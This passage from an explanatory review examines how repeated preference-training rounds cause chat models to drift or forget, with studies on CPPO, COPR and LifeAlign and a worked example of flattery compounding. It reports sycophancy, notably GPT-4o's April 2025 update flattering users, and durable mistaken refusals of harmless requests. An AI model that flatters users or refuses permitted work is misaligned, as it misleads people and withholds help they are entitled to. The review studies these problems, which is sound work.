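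FRPO still penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference during the safety round. Within the range of penalties that left helpfulness intact, they found that a weaker penalty produced safety behaviour that lasted better through later fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a strong penalty leaves too few models to choose from, and the ones whose reward holds up under later changes may be too far from the reference.

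Durable behaviour is also harder to correct. When Sabbaghi and colleagues followed the safety round with reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the models that kept the most safety gained slightly less helpfulness. During the safety round, the researchers had rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which made mistaken refusals less likely to become permanent. Without this step, a model's mistaken refusals, such as refusing to kill a frozen process, could become as durable as its refusals of harmful requests.

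## What happens over many rounds of conversational updates

Suppose a lab updates its chat model every few months, each time with a penalty for moving away from the previous release. Each round's reward favours something sensible, such as warmth, but also slightly favours flattery. Suppose also that one in a hundred of the original model's replies is flattering, and that each round, at the optimum, multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e, or about 2.7.

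| After round | Share of flattering replies | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.09 | 3.20 |

A limit of 0.125 per round would have allowed all six updates. The steps add up to about 0.41, but the final model is 3.20 from the original.

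Ordinary distances can't do this, because a direct route is never longer than a detour (the triangle inequality). KL divergence has no such rule. For two rounds,

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + E over π₂ of log( π₁ / π₀ )

The last term is the round 1 change averaged over the round 2 model's replies. When the lab measured round 1 on its own, it averaged the same change over the round 1 model's replies, few of which were flattering. Later rounds make flattery common, which makes the average larger.

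Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any set of replies, obeys the triangle inequality. It is at most √(KL/2), so if each round changes the model by a KL divergence of 0.125, the distance per round is at most 0.25. After four rounds, the total distance is at most 1, which is the maximum possible between any two models.

Changes in log-odds add up across rounds. If one round rewards warmth and the next penalises it equally, the changes cancel. If each round's direction is random, 25 rounds with steps of 1 typically leave a net change of about 5, whereas 25 steps in the same direction leave a net change of 25. A small bias shared by every round is therefore more dangerous than frequent reversals in a lab's preferences about tone.

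If every round used the original model as the reference and the same reward, flattery would stay at 2.7% however many rounds the lab ran. A wanted behaviour that started at 1% and earned the same extra reward would also stay at 2.7%. The lab could lower β to make the wanted behaviour more common, but flattery would then rise too.

### Choosing what to keep

Early experiments on continual preference learning used a moving reference and tried to be selective about what it protected. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) motivates its method with shifts in government policy and public opinion during the Covid pandemic, but tests it on a milder change of topic. A small GPT-2 model learned to summarise Reddit posts about relationships, then posts on 28 other topics, such as books and cooking, without access to the earlier data.

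CPPO (continual proximal policy optimisation) gives each sampled reply x two weights, a for learning and b for retention:

a(x) · (PPO objective) − b(x) · ( log π(x) − log π_previous(x) )²

The weights depend on whether the reply's probability and reward are unusually high or low:

| Reply | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high reward | Raised | Raised |
| Likely, low reward | Raised | Lowered |
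| Unlikely, high reward | Raised | Lowered |
| Unlikely, low reward | Lowered | Lowered |

All other replies keep weights of about 1. The model therefore retains old behaviors that still earn a high reward, and the previous model has less influence where it was wrong.

A larger reward model, trained on preferences from both sets of posts, scored the final summaries at 3.21 with CPPO and 2.61 with ordinary PPO. The score on relationship posts fell by 0.08 during PPO's second round but rose by 0.16 during CPPO's. Overlap with human-written summaries was slightly lower with CPPO, but people who rated summaries of 100 posts preferred CPPO's. Retention helped much more when its weight varied between replies. With the learning weights in place, the score on the second set of posts was 2.44 without retention, 2.52 with the same retention weight on every reply, and about 3 with the full method. However,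 both rounds rewarded good summaries, so the model never had to give up a preference it had learned.

Continual optimal policy regularisation (COPR), from Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, keeps some old data. They trained Llama 7B to answer questions helpfully and harmlessly, then to summarise Reddit posts, then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In each round the target is the previous model tilted by the new reward, restricted to the replies that people have ranked. The method stores these targets for 5% of the prompts, and later rounds must stay close to them:

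average of ( log P(y) − log P*ᵢ(y) )² ≤ dᵢ

P*ᵢ is the stored target from round i, and P is the current model's distribution over the same replies. Each constraint has a multiplier that grows while the model violates the constraint and shrinks otherwise.

| Method | Average score at the end | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT in sequence | 0.720 | −0.043 |
| CPPO | 0.742 | −0.031 |
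| DPO with 5% replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| COPR without the constraints | 0.712 | −0.056 |
| Retraining on all the tasks | 0.786 | – |

The advantage in overall score seems better supported than the advantage in retention. An earlier version of the paper, *COPR* (2024), used a somewhat different loss and reported a change of −0.029 on earlier tasks, slightly worse than DPO with replay. COPR's average score ranged from 0.762 to 0.784 across four task orders.

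Replay can itself cause drift in preference training. DPO's loss on a pair never reaches zero, so each time the developer replays an old pair, training slightly widens the gap in likelihood between the two replies. COPR's targets set a finite gap, and training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. This may be why COPR's outputs were more varied. In them, 66% of word pairs were distinct, compared with 42% for DPO with replay and 69% for human text.

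COPR's limits on drift may loosen over many rounds. The method sets each limit, dᵢ, to the model's distance from the old target when training begins. If it resets dᵢ every round, any drift that one round fails to prevent is allowed in the next. The stored targets would also make it harder to deliberately reverse earlier training. A lab that wanted gloomier film reviews in round 4 would have to find and delete the stored examples of cheerful ones.

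### Six kinds of preference in a row

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) on six sets of preferences in sequence, covering following instructions, answering like a human expert, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Their method replays old pairs and multiplies the DPO loss by (1 − σ(r))², where r is β times the model's improvement over the reference for that pair, so the model gets very little further training on pairs where it has already improved a lot.

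After each round, the method also edits the LoRA update. It drops the weakest components, keeping 90% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values), and halves the part that lies along the directions of earlier rounds' updates.

DeepSeek's chat model scored the replies:

| Method | Average score at the end | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
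| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all six at once | 57.0 | – |

Most of the benefit came from editing the updates. The final score was 55.6 with replay, editing and the ordinary DPO loss, compared with 51.8 with the new loss but no editing.

Both parts could make a reversal harder. The extra factor in the loss measures improvement against the reference, so it worsens the early fading of DPO's updates, known as premature satisfaction. In Yuan and colleagues' example, it would cut the gradient weight from DPO's 0.119 to about 0.005. Halving the overlap with earlier updates also treats every overlap as a conflict, even one that corrects an earlier mistake. None of the six tasks required the model to undo another, so the scores don't measure whether reversals become harder.

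### Preferences that conflict and preferences that agree

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) chose pairs of goals that relate to each other in different ways. They used DPO with LoRA to train the chat version of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on one goal and then on the other. The reference in each stage was the model at the start of that stage, but they scored every checkpoint against the original chat model.

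The scores below are all for the first goal. Each is the share of preference pairs on which the model favours the preferred reply more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

| First goal, then second | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% |
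| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Training for harmlessness erased most of the earlier gain in helpfulness on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chat replies. The average margin between preferred and rejected replies fell by 68.8%, and it fell most for the pairs the model had ranked with the most confidence. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety signal is much stronger, harmlessness persisted. Whether a preference lasts seems to depend on how strongly the model learned it and on the training that follows.

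When the goals of the two stages agreed, their changes added up. The honesty margin increased from 5.3 after the first stage to 13.1 after training on instruction following, although the share of improved pairs barely rose. Changes added up in the same way in the flattery example, but here the effect was helpful. If the second stage had favoured an unwanted habit from the first, a moving reference would have let that habit grow too.

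Bhandari and colleagues found that the second stage's gradients were nearly at right angles to those of the first goal, and concluded that direct opposition between the two is unlikely to be the main cause of forgetting. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because the adapter has 84 million trainable parameters, and almost any two directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles.

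### A withdrawn update and a changing target

A single conversational update can change a model's behaviour a lot, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI attributed this to giving immediate thumbs-up ratings too much weight compared with what users valued over time.

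The failure came from a single update, so it isn't clear evidence of slow drift. It does show a possible source of shared bias, since every later round that used the same ratings would push the model the same way. Restarting from a pretrained base each time might not prevent this, because the bias would be in the reward, not the inherited weights. Fortune (2025) consulted researchers who thought small fixes might help but removing sycophancy altogether would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

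Another difficulty is that people want different things. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. Users would disagree about whether some responses are flattery or encouragement.

Developers also change the target behaviour deliberately. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the published Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI announced that one revision described a default conversational style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In the same revision, OpenAI embraced intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. To follow this revision, a model trained on stricter guidance might have to unlearn some refusals.

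Dropping the request for warmth from a later version wouldn't by itself remove the habit; to do that, the lab would have to reward a different style. If warm and plain replies earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. A lab would therefore keep the old warmth by default, whether its reference was its last release or an older model trained on the same guidance.

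OpenAI's account of the April update discusses reward signals and tests, and the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Neither document shows which reference model OpenAI used, if any, or how strong the penalty was, so we can't tell from them whether a different reference would have prevented the flattery.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines continual alignment by its changing target. Its general loss takes the current preference loss, adds a penalty for moving away from earlier policies, and subtracts an optional term for remembered preferences. The penalty is meant to preserve "historically validated alignment behavior", but after a change like OpenAI's, someone has to decide which old behaviour still counts as validated.

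### What a customer can still change

A company that uses a model through a vendor's service usually can't choose the reference at all. It can write instructions, but each conversation starts again from the behaviour that the vendor trained. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, models this as a KL budget. The set contains every distribution over recommendations p with

KL( p ‖ p₀ ) ≤ κ

where p₀ is the model's behaviour under neutral instructions and κ is how far instructions can move it. If the model chooses one of two options with probability p₀, bringing it to an even split requires

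κ ≥ ½ · ln( 1 / (4 · p₀ · (1 − p₀)) )

This is 0.51 for a model that chooses the option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%.

To test how firmly models hold their positions, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production or carry on and monitor it. Each dilemma had a cautious option of the kind that safety training favours. Park asked each model 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors. Park counted a reversal when a model that favoured the cautious option under neutral wording chose it less than half the time under pressure.

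| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama models differ only in post-training, so post-training caused the difference in their results. It's less clear that the pretrained model was flexible in any useful sense. In the ten dilemmas where it favoured caution, it did so only 58% of the time on average, so a small nudge in any direction could change its preference. Rigidity can also be desirable, and many customers would welcome the fact that GPT-5 mini and Claude never reversed on physical safety or honesty. GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of the cases about the welfare of third parties, compared with 11% for Claude, so the trade-offs a customer can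 adjust depend partly on the vendor.

Post-training also changed which groups the Llama models prioritized. When Park asked them to rank five groups affected by a business decision, the share of rankings that put shareholders first fell from 69% for the pretrained version to 28% for the chat version, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

Park uses the KL budget to describe behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show what penalty a vendor used in training. A model could resist pressure because training rewarded resistance, even if the loss included no reference. Either way, instructions don't accumulate from one conversation to the next, which protects customers from drift they would cause themselves, but each vendor update can move p₀ without their consent.

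### Train against a near model, audit against a distant one

A lab could let the training reference move and keep the original chat model out of the loss, using it only for measurement. Jiang and colleagues' recommendations for industrial models are compatible with this: evaluations that are comparable across versions, release decisions based on the risk of regression, and a rollback ready if a release goes wrong. OpenAI could withdraw its April update because it still had an earlier version to return to.

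In the flattery example, suppose the lab investigates once the log-odds of flattery have risen by 2 since the original model. It would investigate after round 2, when flattery is at 7%. If it applied the same threshold to each round separately, it would never investigate, since no round adds more than 1. Tracking log-odds this way only works for behaviour the lab thought to test. Total KL divergence from the original also covers untested behaviour, but it was only 0.08 after round 2, and every wanted change raises it too.

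An audit doesn't hold back wanted changes, which is its main advantage over a permanent penalty. But it doesn't prevent unwanted changes by itself. Someone has to decide whether each change was intended, and retrain the model or roll it back if it wasn't.

Bhandari and colleagues tested part of this combination by training against a moving reference and scoring against a fixed one, but they ran only two stages and didn't use the scores to influence training. COPR comes closer to putting both references in the loss. It uses the previous model for new prompts and stored targets for old ones, and its results were much worse without those targets. To test whether an audit can replace a permanent penalty, researchers would need to run perhaps a dozen rounds, include at least one deliberate reversal, use the audit to stop or undo a round, and compare the result with a model whose reference never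 moved.
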